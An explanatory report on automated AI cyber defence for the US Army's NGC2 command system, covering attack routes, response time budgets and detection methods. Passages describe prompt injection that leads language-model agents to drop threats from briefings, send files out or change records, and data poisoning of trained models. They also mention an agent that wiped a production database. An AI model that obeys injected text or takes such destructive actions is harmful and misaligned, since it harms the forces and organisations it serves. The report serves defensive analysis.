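# Autonomous AI defence of AI-based military command systems against cyberattack

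## AI-based command systems and what it means to defend them automatically

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Some C2 software now uses AI models to combine sensor data, recommend actions or carry out staff tasks. An enemy who breaks into this software, or feeds it false data, can mislead or paralyse the force that depends on it. Autonomous cyber defence uses other software to detect such attacks and respond to them, at least partly without waiting for a person.

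The US Army has a small working example of automatic defence in its new battlefield platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which it tested at Fort Irwin in July 2026. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division describes an episode from recent testing in which monitoring tools detected an application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Axios did not report whether the tools used AI or what the investigators found.

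Quarantine, or isolation, means cutting a machine or application off from the rest of the network. A defender can also block traffic, revoke an account or restore a machine from a clean copy. Security staff use the term playbook for a fixed rule that triggers a set response to a set alert, and a playbook would have been enough for what Rangel described. A defensive agent is software that observes a network, decides on defensive actions and carries out some of them itself. It chooses actions by following a policy, a written or learned rule that links what it observes to what it does. The hope is that such an agent can cope with attacks for which nobody wrote a playbook, and can take into account how much a response would disrupt the unit using the network.

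### What AI adds to command

The UK Ministry of Defence treats C2 as a "socio-technical system". *Command and Control in the Future* (Lucas, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) adopts the phrase to stress that people and organisation matter as much as equipment. An attacker can therefore disrupt C2 without stopping the machines, if a false picture on the screen leads competent staff to give the wrong orders.

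NGC2 replaces separate Army systems for artillery fire, logistics and airspace with shared data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Soldiers see more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in a single interface. The Army has built this interface around Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril. Bailey (2026), in *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*, lists four layers of NGC2, from top to bottom: applications; data and AI; infrastructure, such as servers; and transport, meaning the radio, satellite and 5G links.

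Bailey describes an artillery rehearsal in Hawaii that used data fusion, the merging of many feeds into one picture. Forward observers, the soldiers who look for targets, used hand-held devices to pull data from ground and air sensors. The data went to both the shared platform and the application that runs artillery missions at the same time, and algorithms identified each type of data to publish it to the headquarters' common map.

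Some systems go a step further and make recommendations. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which the 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviews each nomination and decides whether to order fire. Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, are also beginning to take on staff work. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds.

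Pooling data also helps intruders. In September 2025 an internal Army memo rated the early NGC2 prototype "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and its partner Palantir denied that anyone had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of the process of sorting and fixing weaknesses. By the summer of 2026 officials were telling Axios that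 every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before admission, and that scanning continued during use.

The missing log matters more to automatic defence than the other faults. Without a record of user activity, even a very good detector can hardly tell a thief using a stolen account from the account's owner.

The system is also growing quickly. The July exercise lasted 10 days and involved some 10,000 participants and 90 technologies (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). In October Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2, starting with I Corps, a Pacific-oriented formation based in Washington state (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). By then, III Armored Corps was receiving only the lower two layers, infrastructure and transport (Lawrence,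 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

In the desert, soldiers cooled overheating hardware with T-shirts soaked in ice water, some lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. A defensive agent on such a network has to distinguish an intrusion from an overheating server or a dropped connection.

### The defensive loop

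Cyber defence is a cycle of five steps, and much confusion about "autonomous" defence comes from treating them as a single act. The table shows each step alongside the NGC2 quarantine.

| Step | What the defender does | The NGC2 episode |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Collects logs, network traffic and records of what programs do | Monitoring tools did this |
| Detect | Tells an attack from a fault or from odd but honest use | Tools flagged the behaviour; people investigated its cause |
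| Decide | Picks a response, weighing the harm of the attack against the harm of the response | Automatic, by an unreported method |
| Act | Carries out the response | Tools quarantined the application |
| Recover | Removes the intruder, restores service and checks that the system is clean | Unreported |

The tools acted before anyone knew whether there had been an attack. Such containment gives people time to judge what happened, but soldiers lose a healthy application whenever the alarm is false.

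Machines already do nearly all the observing, since no staff could read the raw logs of a modern network. They also do much of the detecting and carry out simple actions unaided, such as quarantining suspect files, which antivirus programs have done for decades. People still make most of the decisions about which response to choose when each would damage the mission in a different way, and about when a system is clean enough to trust again. Research on defensive agents aims mainly to automate the choice of response.

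### Who approves, who watches

Military writing classifies automated systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene, either by design or because a communications link has failed.

The NGC2 quarantine went ahead without prior approval, so the investigators were at most on the loop, and even that term slightly overstates their control. If a quarantine takes a second, the person watching cannot stop it and can only undo it afterwards. Human control over fast actions therefore depends on whether they are reversible and how much damage accumulates before somebody reverses them. It also depends on communications. If the enemy jams the radio, an agent that a headquarters was supervising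 may end up operating with humans out of the loop. These categories of human control fit individual actions better than whole products, because one agent may block a hostile address on its own authority but need human approval to shut down a shared database.

Defensive software can also be classified by whether it issues warnings, recommends responses or acts on its own. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) similarly divides language models in command into chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act. In cyber defence, the three types differ in the harm a mistake can do. A false warning wastes an analyst's time. A bad recommendation does harm only if somebody accepts it, although a busy officer who sees a high confidence score may well do so. A wrong action by the software starts doing harm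 at once.

Official assurances tend to leave this unclear. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who runs the Army's network programmes, told Bailey that AI would remain a "decision aid", and the Department of War promises that Agent Network will not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements concern the conduct of operations, not the tools that defend the network. In NGC2, those tools have already acted without human approval. An assurance that a command system keeps a human in the loop may therefore not cover its network defences.

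### From fixed rules to language models

Automatic response to intrusion began with fixed rules. Firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems dropped traffic that matched a known pattern. Later, playbooks combined several steps, such as isolating a machine and notifying an analyst, in response to a given alert on a given kind of machine. Rules are quick and easy to audit, but they miss attackers who change their tools. A rule written for an office network will also cut off a command post's radio server as it would a printer, without regard to the server's importance.

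NATO took up the military version of the problem in 2016, when it set up a research group, IST-152, on autonomous agents for cyber defence. Its members explained their reasoning in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018). They expected enemy malware to get into tactical networks, and jamming or radio silence to cut those networks off from the distant centres where analysts normally work. Vehicle crews would have neither the skill nor the time to fight malware themselves, so the agent would have to do most of its work alone. At the time, the group knew of no agent that had all the required abilities.

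One of the methods that Kott and colleagues sketched was a neural network that learns what reward to expect from its next action. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. A designer builds a simulated network, awards points for keeping machines uncompromised and services running, and lets the agent play through many thousands of attacks, so no one has to write a rule for each situation. However, the agent learns exactly what the points reward and what the simulator contains, which may differ from what a commander wants and how a real network behaves.

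Agents built on large language models are the newest candidates for automated defence. They can read alerts and incident reports in ordinary language, propose a response and, if given access, carry it out. They may also be part of what needs defending. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that a Defense Department intelligence-security official described keeping track of how every agent performs as a major challenge. The article also cites a company whose agent wiped a production database, which shows that an agent with broad access can accidentally cause the same damage as an attacker.

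### Speed against fragility

Can a defensive AI detect an attack on an AI-based command system and respond in real time without waiting for a person, and where should it wait for one? The two broad answers to these questions are in tension.

The first is that defence at human speed will lose. In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Pihelgas and Panico (2018) write that human operators cannot react fast enough to cyberattacks on densely connected military systems, and cannot easily reach many of the machines. Kott and colleagues call reliance on human defenders "untenable on the future battlefield". Their argument would hold even against slow malware, because a remote expert cannot help if the link is jammed. However, they assume a heavily contested battlefield and consider only a single vehicle, vessel or drone with some computers already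 compromised or under suspicion. Those conditions differ from those at a division headquarters with working satellite links and an on-site cyber team.

They also acknowledge that an agent's action may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or destroy data. They would weigh that risk against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. This comparison favours acting if the attack is real and waiting if the alarm is false, but the agent has to choose before it knows which is the case.

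Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, give the opposing answer, which they call the fragility trap. They start from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. All else being equal, the side that completes the loop faster wins. Military planners have therefore valued AI for its speed, but Simpson and colleagues think this neglects how a learned model fails.

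Such a model, they explain, builds a simplified map of the situations in its training data and assigns each new observation to the nearest region. If something happens that the map lacks, the model still returns an answer, perhaps with high confidence. Frequent retraining does not fix this, because the model being updated may have been wrong about the world from the start. Yet a command system most needs to catch rare events, above all the outbreak of a war, and the enemy is looking for just such a surprise. Even 99% confidence in a prediction offers little reassurance if the remaining 1% is irreversible. Speed makes the problem worse. They compare it to the stock-market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms drove prices down too quickly for people to step in, and two highly automated militaries might slip into intense fighting the same way. A force becomes more exposed to this kind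 of failure as it gives AI more functions that need context and judgement.

This argument is conceptual, not experimental, and concerns theatre-level command. Simpson and colleagues explicitly exclude the control of single vehicles and small units, where the NATO group began. They do not oppose automation in general, but would decide how far to automate each function by how urgently it needs speed and how much damage a mistake would do. Doing nothing about incoming hypersonic missiles is so dangerous that full AI control may be worth the risk of error, whereas approving a hypersonic attack needs context more than speed. They would also have a "chaos team" feed the AI extreme and unlikely scenarios to expose its failures in rehearsal, before they occur in real operations.

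By the same test, the NGC2 quarantine looks like a fair candidate for automation, because malware can spread while people deliberate and isolating one of 40 applications leaves most of the system working. It is no longer a fair candidate if the suspect application passes fire missions to the guns, or if the agent proposes to isolate the data layer that all the applications use. Either step would nominally be a cyber-defence measure, but it would take away a commander's means of command. An attacker who learned how to provoke it could cause that loss with little need for malware.

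## How such systems are attacked and how fast a defence must act

An attacker can reach an AI-based command system through its machines and accounts, its communications links, its data feeds, its trained models, its language-model agents or the software that suppliers deliver. The commander's losses, the evidence left behind and the time a defender has to act all depend on the route. That time ranges from seconds to months.

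### Machines and accounts

Most intrusions start on an ordinary computer. The attacker exploits a flaw in a program or tricks someone into revealing a password, then moves from machine to machine, collecting more passwords, until they reach something valuable. In a headquarters, that could be the server that runs the shared map. The commander will notice at once if the intruder wipes the server, but if the intruder only copies the plans, the display stays correct while the enemy learns what is coming.

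An intruder who moves around a network usually leaves a trail, because computers log sign-ins, new programs and connections to other machines. But those logs may be incomplete or already deleted when investigators need them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Spies favoured routers and similar network devices, which have little storage and cannot run the usual monitoring software. One of their tools, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. Organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder they could no longer tell how the break-in had happened.

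Defenders can reset passwords and rebuild machines from clean copies, but they cannot take back stolen plans. Rebuilding has also become harder, since the ransomware gangs in Mandiant's cases now attack the backups. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, describes an attacker who, with the help of AI agents, broke into a company network in under 10 hours. According to Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that reported the case, the attacker used the agents to set up overlapping ways back in through login keys, cloud accounts and the tools that build and release software. Quarantining one machine would have closed only one of these routes.

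### Communications links

An enemy can jam a link, eavesdrop on it or, if the encryption is weak, alter what it carries. Jamming cuts the commander off from units. Fusion software may keep showing each unit's last reported position, and unless the display also shows the age of the data, a forty-minute-old map looks current. Operators can usually see interference on their receivers, though they may blame it on a broken antenna or a hill in the way. Eavesdropping is harder to notice. Kutscher describes intruders who use the traffic-recording functions built into network devices to read passwords and data in transit.

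A jammed link works again without repair once the jamming stops, but an order that arrives an hour late may be useless.

### Data feeds

In June 2026 the Army settled on a common data layer for NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril leads the work, which connects data held on systems ranging from soldiers' devices to distant cloud servers. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's command networks, wants to gather the data in one protected place and run AI on it there, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

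One false report can reach every application that reads from the shared layer. An attacker might send one by taking over a sensor's account, or fool the sensor itself with decoy vehicles or false navigation signals, which requires no access to the network. Either way, the commander sees nonexistent forces or overlooks real ones.

A stolen account may leave unusual sign-ins in the logs, but a decoy that fools a sensor leaves only valid entries, because the message did come from a genuine sensor. Staff can delete a false report once they identify it, but by then other software may have merged it into estimates and recommendations. Staff can find the affected estimates and recommendations only if the system recorded which data went into each.

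### Trained models

An attacker can do longer-lasting harm by corrupting the data used to train a model. This kind of data poisoning teaches the model a false rule along with the true ones, for instance that vehicles of a certain appearance are harmless. The model may still pass every ordinary test, because testers have no reason to include vehicles that look like that. Another attack leaves the model unchanged but gives it an input, such as a painted pattern, that a person would see correctly and the model misclassifies.

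Attackers can build such an input more easily if they have a copy of the model to practise on. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) discusses a threat report, published by Anthropic in September 2026, that covers hackers Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system from a military drone maker and spent several days taking it apart. Saxton mentions no attempt to fool the drones, but a thief with the kit can practise doing so without the owner seeing the failed attempts.

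The main difference between a corrupted model and a hacked machine is the lack of evidence. An intruder on a machine has to run programs and open connections, and logs record both. A corrupted model runs on a healthy server and answers authorised users in the usual format, so the log shows an ordinary request and reply. The wrong reply is as plausible as a correct one, and an officer has no reason to doubt it without independent information, such as a scout's report. The original break-in may have left a trace, but perhaps months earlier and on a contractor's server.

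Engineers can undo poisoning by restoring a version of the model from before the bad data came in, provided they kept one and know when that was. Otherwise they have to clean the data and retrain. A misleading input doesn't change the model, so there is nothing to restore, and the same pattern will probably work again until somebody changes the model or stops relying on it.

### Language-model agents

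A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in text that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. In a headquarters, that text might be a captured document or an incoming message that an AI agent summarises for the staff.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises may leave a threat out of the morning briefing, while one with access to other systems may send files to the enemy or change records. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its February *Global Threat Report* that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations and used the tools to generate commands that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. According to Coker's (2026) summary of Microsoft's annual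 security report, whoever takes over an agent also gains its connections to other services.

Prompt injection leaves evidence, since the hidden text usually stays in the message store and the agent's actions appear in the logs. But the agent acts under its own legitimate account, so investigators have to connect a normal-looking action with a sentence hidden in a document. They can then delete the text and reverse changes to records, but they can't recall files the agent has sent out.

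The Army's effort to defend the AI it uses is at a "very nascent stage", according to Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*). A defensive agent built on a language model has the same weakness.

### Suppliers' software and the September 2025 memo

Attackers can also corrupt software before the customer installs it. CrowdStrike (2026) found in its August *Threat Hunting Report* that hackers linked to North Korea had poisoned 131 trusted packages for AI frameworks, the ready-made components developers use to build AI programs. The harm could take any of the forms above. The software arrives through an approved channel, and the first evidence of tampering may be in the supplier's systems. Removing a poisoned component requires finding every system that contains it, which is hard if nobody kept a list.

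NGC2, with applications from over 60 vendors, has many such channels. This was one reason an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025 rated the early prototype "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official who signed the memo, wrote that the Army could not verify that the software was secure, and based the rating on the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access". Chiulli also blamed the way the Army was building the system: "There seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

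Within a month, the Army said it had dealt with several of the risks. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Sunday Guardian (2025) that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Two news organisations saw the memo itself, so its findings are well established, but the repairs are reported only by officials and companies with a stake in the programme. Army Cyber Command has since assessed the platform's defences alongside its field tests. Eubank told Axios that the findings went straight to the developers, but did not say what they were.

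Garciga also expected the Army to let Palantir's cloud service, on which NGC2 relies, deploy software updates more quickly. Fixes would then reach troops sooner, but so would any poisoned update that got past the checks.

### The time budget

A defender responding to an intrusion is in a race, and wins it if

**detection + triage + approval + action < time the attacker needs to reach the goal**

Triage means working out whether an alert is real and how serious it is. The attacker's time to spread and the defender's time to respond are both measured from the moment the attacker gets in. Suppose tools need 5 minutes to raise an alert, an analyst needs 20 to triage it, an officer needs 15 to approve a response and the response takes 2. The total is 42 minutes. If the attacker spreads beyond the first machine in 30 minutes, the defence is 12 minutes late, even though no one delayed.

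Published intrusion times range from seconds to hours. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to a second. Among criminals it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) collects further figures. In July 2026 an AI agent completed a whole attack on one of Amazon's honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attackers) in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. In the fastest cases that Unit 42 investigated, attackers went from entry to stealing data in 72 minutes. Saxton gives three hours for getting from a stolen access token (a digital pass that stands in for a password) to full administrator rights.

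The table compares these speeds with the illustrative defender's. The second version of the defender can respond without approval, and in the third the software also acts without waiting for an analyst's judgement. Results are in minutes and rounded.

| What the attacker achieves | Time needed | Analyst and officer (42 min) | Analyst only (27 min) | Neither (7 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a second machine, fastest case | 27 seconds | 42 late | 27 late | 7 late |
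| Completes an attack on a decoy | 12 min 42 s | 29 late | 14 late | 6 to spare |
| Reaches a second machine, criminal average | 29 min | 13 late | 2 to spare | 22 to spare |
| Steals data, fastest Unit 42 cases | 72 min | 30 to spare | 45 to spare | 65 to spare |
| Gains full administrator rights | 3 hours | 138 to spare | 153 to spare | 173 to spare |

Dropping the approval step makes the defender just fast enough to beat the average criminal, but many intrusions are faster than average. To beat the agent on the decoy machine, the defender must also drop triage, which means acting on alerts that nobody has checked, including false ones. Even the fully automatic defender is too late in the 27-second case. Only a barrier already in place, or software that detects and acts within seconds, would have helped.

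CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion in 1 minute, investigating it in 10 and repairing the damage in 60, or 71 minutes if the steps run one after another. That fitted within the average breakout time of 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report. By its 2025 report the average had fallen to 48 minutes, too short to complete the three steps in sequence. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on attackers, told Columbus that the rule was "kind of dead". CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time as well, but has not agreed on a replacement.

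AI agents account for some of the recent acceleration. Meyers estimates that an agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, against dozens for a person. At that rate, it issues some 375 commands in the 15 minutes the officer in the example spends on approval. Agents also recover quickly. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, security controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and 29 seconds later it was trying another way to reach the server that manages the network's accounts. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords. The "action" in the budget therefore has to stop the attacker, and blocking a single connection may not be enough.

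These figures need some caution because they come largely from companies that sell faster defences, and because they describe business networks, mostly under attack by criminals. Nobody has published comparable times for a military command network, where low-bandwidth radio links would slow an intruder down but might slow the defenders even more. Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds is also easy to misread. It is the median time in 2025 between a first break-in and the handover of access to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The handover is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. The figure does not measure how long an attack takes, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that the pattern appeared in only 9% of investigations.

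The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer group that helps organisations find and fix security flaws. The incident list on its DIVD CSIRT site includes a break-in "involving AI agents" on 21 September 2026. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two previously unknown flaws in DIVD's ticketing software let an agent take full control of the server within seconds, steal data and move on to other services. DIVD detected the intrusion in 19 minutes. It then took 19 hours to begin its response, partly because the volunteers had to meet in person and draw up a plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection took about 1% of the total time, so instant detection would have saved only those 19 minutes. A military cyber team on shift would respond faster than volunteers, but it too should time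 each step before deciding which to automate.

A defender can also slow the attacker down. Microsoft's researchers, whom Coker quotes, say that most of what their own test attackers exploit has nothing to do with AI. They blame "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", meaning accounts that can permanently open more than their owners need. In the NGC2 prototype of September 2025, any authorised user could open every application. An intruder with one stolen account would have been able to do the same without breaking through any further barriers, and hardly any response could have been fast enough to prevent it.

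### A wargame about speed

The US Army's leaders are convinced that defence at human speed will fail. On 27 April 2026 they invited 14 technology executives, from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, to the Pentagon for AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. The half-day event is described in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The scenario, reported in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, is set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy uses AI to launch repeated attacks that keep adapting to the Army's defences "arguably faster than a human defender could keep up with", according to Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser.

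Despite the name, the exercise was a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and officers and officials asked questions. Several of the executives' companies sell automated defences. Nobody simulated the attacks step by step, so the exercise did not measure how people or machines would have coped. The organisers also assumed in the scenario that human defenders would be slow, so the discussion is not evidence that they would be.

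The exercise shows what officials believe and plan to do. Pugh told reporters that the Army is already "fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" and now wants agents that also respond. It intends to buy existing tools quickly and test them in two cyber defence units, in pilots of 30 to 90 days. Eubank left with the idea of a "risk continuum" for how much freedom agents should have and a list of 19 lessons, but no product. Eubank also said that defenders have to distinguish human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", which fits the DIVD figures well.

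### Slow attacks and flaws removed in advance

Many serious attacks are slow, and automating the response does little against them. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases. If detection takes 122 days, the 15 minutes for approval in the time budget add almost nothing to the total. Organisational delays matter more. Saxton writes that in government a new detection rule takes weeks to go live because a change board must approve it first.

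Poisoning is also slow, because corrupted data must enter a training set and then a model before it can mislead anyone. Engineers then need time to identify the bad data and a version of the model that is still sound. A hasty automatic rollback could remove a healthy model or restore a poisoned one. But once staff suspect a model, they should stop relying on it immediately, particularly if it nominates targets. A commander can give that order within a minute, and the engineers can then take a week to diagnose the problem.

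A slow attack can still end quickly. An intruder who has been in a network for months may be waiting for the first day of a war to wipe its servers, which takes seconds. An automatic response might save some of them, but the defender had a better chance of stopping the attack during the preceding months.

Flaws that developers remove before an attack need no response. One way to find them early is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. This used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, working with a company called Theorem, it had used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for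 years. For one library, the proof establishes that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

That example also shows how narrow a proof can be. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. A library free of memory errors will still pass on a false sensor report or open a file for someone with a stolen password. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, so flawless software would still have left them most of their other routes.

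Telling somebody to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic", Eubank told reporters, because AI agents find and attack flaws faster than people can close them. Published figures largely support this view. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited a flaw on average seven days before the patch came out, when there was nothing to install. CrowdStrike's August report found China-linked hackers exploiting critical flaws within 24 hours of the first public demonstration. But Eubank's objection applies only to repairs after release, not to flaws that developers find and remove before the software reaches a unit, and it is not a reason to patch slowly. DoW OIG (2026), the inspector general of the Department of War, warned in July that irregular scanning and late repairs could let an enemy move through the department's network to sensitive mission data.

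The Army's networks mix old and new systems from many suppliers, so it will have to keep using unproved software for a long time. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* that when a flaw already interests attackers, companies increasingly block the route to it first and install the patch afterwards. Software could apply such a block in seconds and remove it if it hindered a unit.

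## Detecting an attack

Automatic defence depends on detection, because a block that takes seconds to apply helps only if the attack is real. Defenders can look for known signs of an attack, look for departures from normal behaviour, or have a language model read the alerts and work out which belong together.

### Known signs and unusual behaviour

A signature is a pattern taken from an earlier attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or a telltale command. Software can check an event against its signatures in about a microsecond, and the analyst gets a clear reason for the alert. Signatures miss anything that nobody has described yet, and attackers can now vary their tools easily. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes PromptLock, a demonstration by New York University researchers in which a language model writes new malicious code on every run, so a fingerprint taken from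 one victim may not match the code used on the next.

Some intruders use the administration programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own tools. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested detectors on commands used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that works this way. Two standard classifiers had 98.7% and 99.3% accuracy in ordinary validation but caught only 50% and 58% of the malicious commands. Their training data held 15 harmless commands for each malicious one, so a program that called everything harmless would have had almost 94% accuracy. SENTINEL's own detector caught 94% of the malicious commands, but it also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, which on a busy network would produce more false alarms than staff could handle.

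Anomaly detection software learns a baseline of normal activity, such as which machines each account uses, at what hours, and how much data it moves, and flags whatever does not fit. It needs no description of the attack, so it can catch a stolen account or a new technique. It also flags new staff, new software and people working late, and it misses an intruder who behaves like the account's owner or who was already inside when the software learned its baseline.

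Attacks are hard to detect in real logs. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published sign-in records from a period when a red team, meaning attackers working for the defender, was active on its network. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) analysed 13,102 user-days (one user's activity on one day) from these records, of which 60 contained red-team activity. The best method was an isolation forest, which scores how easily a record can be separated from the rest. Only about 7% of the ten user-days it ranked highest each day contained red-team activity, and it found 5 of the 47 affected users. The paper's own detector did worse. More elaborate learning does not always help. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that a plain list of previously seen activity, with an alert for anything not on it, scored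 better than learned detectors on all four datasets, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

Weak signals are worth more in combination. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared detection methods on a simulated company network modelled on Google's published designs, with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. One method, fusion, gives every user and machine a risk score r between 0 and 1. When a detector raises a signal of weight w, the score changes to

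**new risk = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)**

If an odd sign-in has weight 0.5 and an unusual download soon afterwards has weight 0.4, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7, which is Canale's threshold for an alert. Frequent signals get less weight, and the risk halves every six hours. Another version passes part of each signal on to linked accounts and machines, so that clues are still combined when an attack leaves only one in each of several systems.

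| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within a limit of 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Fusion | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Fusion across linked accounts, with rules tuned to the network | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Conditions in the simulation helped fusion, because every system kept complete logs and the software could match each account to its devices. When Canale removed the device list, fusion raised 64% more false alarms. The method in the last row found 97% of attacks of types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 30% of attacks of later types. Fusion is also poorly suited to detecting slow intruders. Letting risk fade over a day instead of an hour, to connect clues further apart, raised false alarms from about 10 to 120 a day, and even a day is short compared with the months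 that the spies in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed.

### Language models as analysts

When an alert comes in, a language model can search the logs for what the same account did before and after, and judge whether there is an innocent explanation. It can connect a strange email, a sign-in from abroad and a bulk download even if no one has written a rule for that combination.

In *LEGION* (2026), Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, hid 74 kinds of attack in the records of simulated companies. Their agents found 82–88% of the indicators they were looking for, such as the attacker's addresses and domains, but only 61–72% of the indicators they reported belonged to the attack. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, though this is only a rough comparison because the task is different. OpenAI's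 GPT-5 did better still in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), judging 98 of 100 alerts correctly.

Models can become much less accurate at detecting attacks when the data is harder. *HIDBench* (2026) tested models on recordings from two rounds of attack exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The share of the models' detections that were correct fell from 84% in the earlier round to 24% in the later one on one set of recordings, and from 78% to 7% on another. Models also struggle without an alert to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a test in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and the leading models of the time failed badly.

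Wrongly closing an alert is the most dangerous mistake, because people may never look at it again. In Canale's simulation, two of Google's Gemini models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Every version dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, so newer models may well do better. The agents failed because they tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

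Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent that needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. One copy of the model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. With the same model, GPT-4.1, the share of missed attack alerts fell to 3.1%, and people had to look at 18.4% of all alerts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy scanning, so the result is little evidence of how well the agent would detect a careful intruder.

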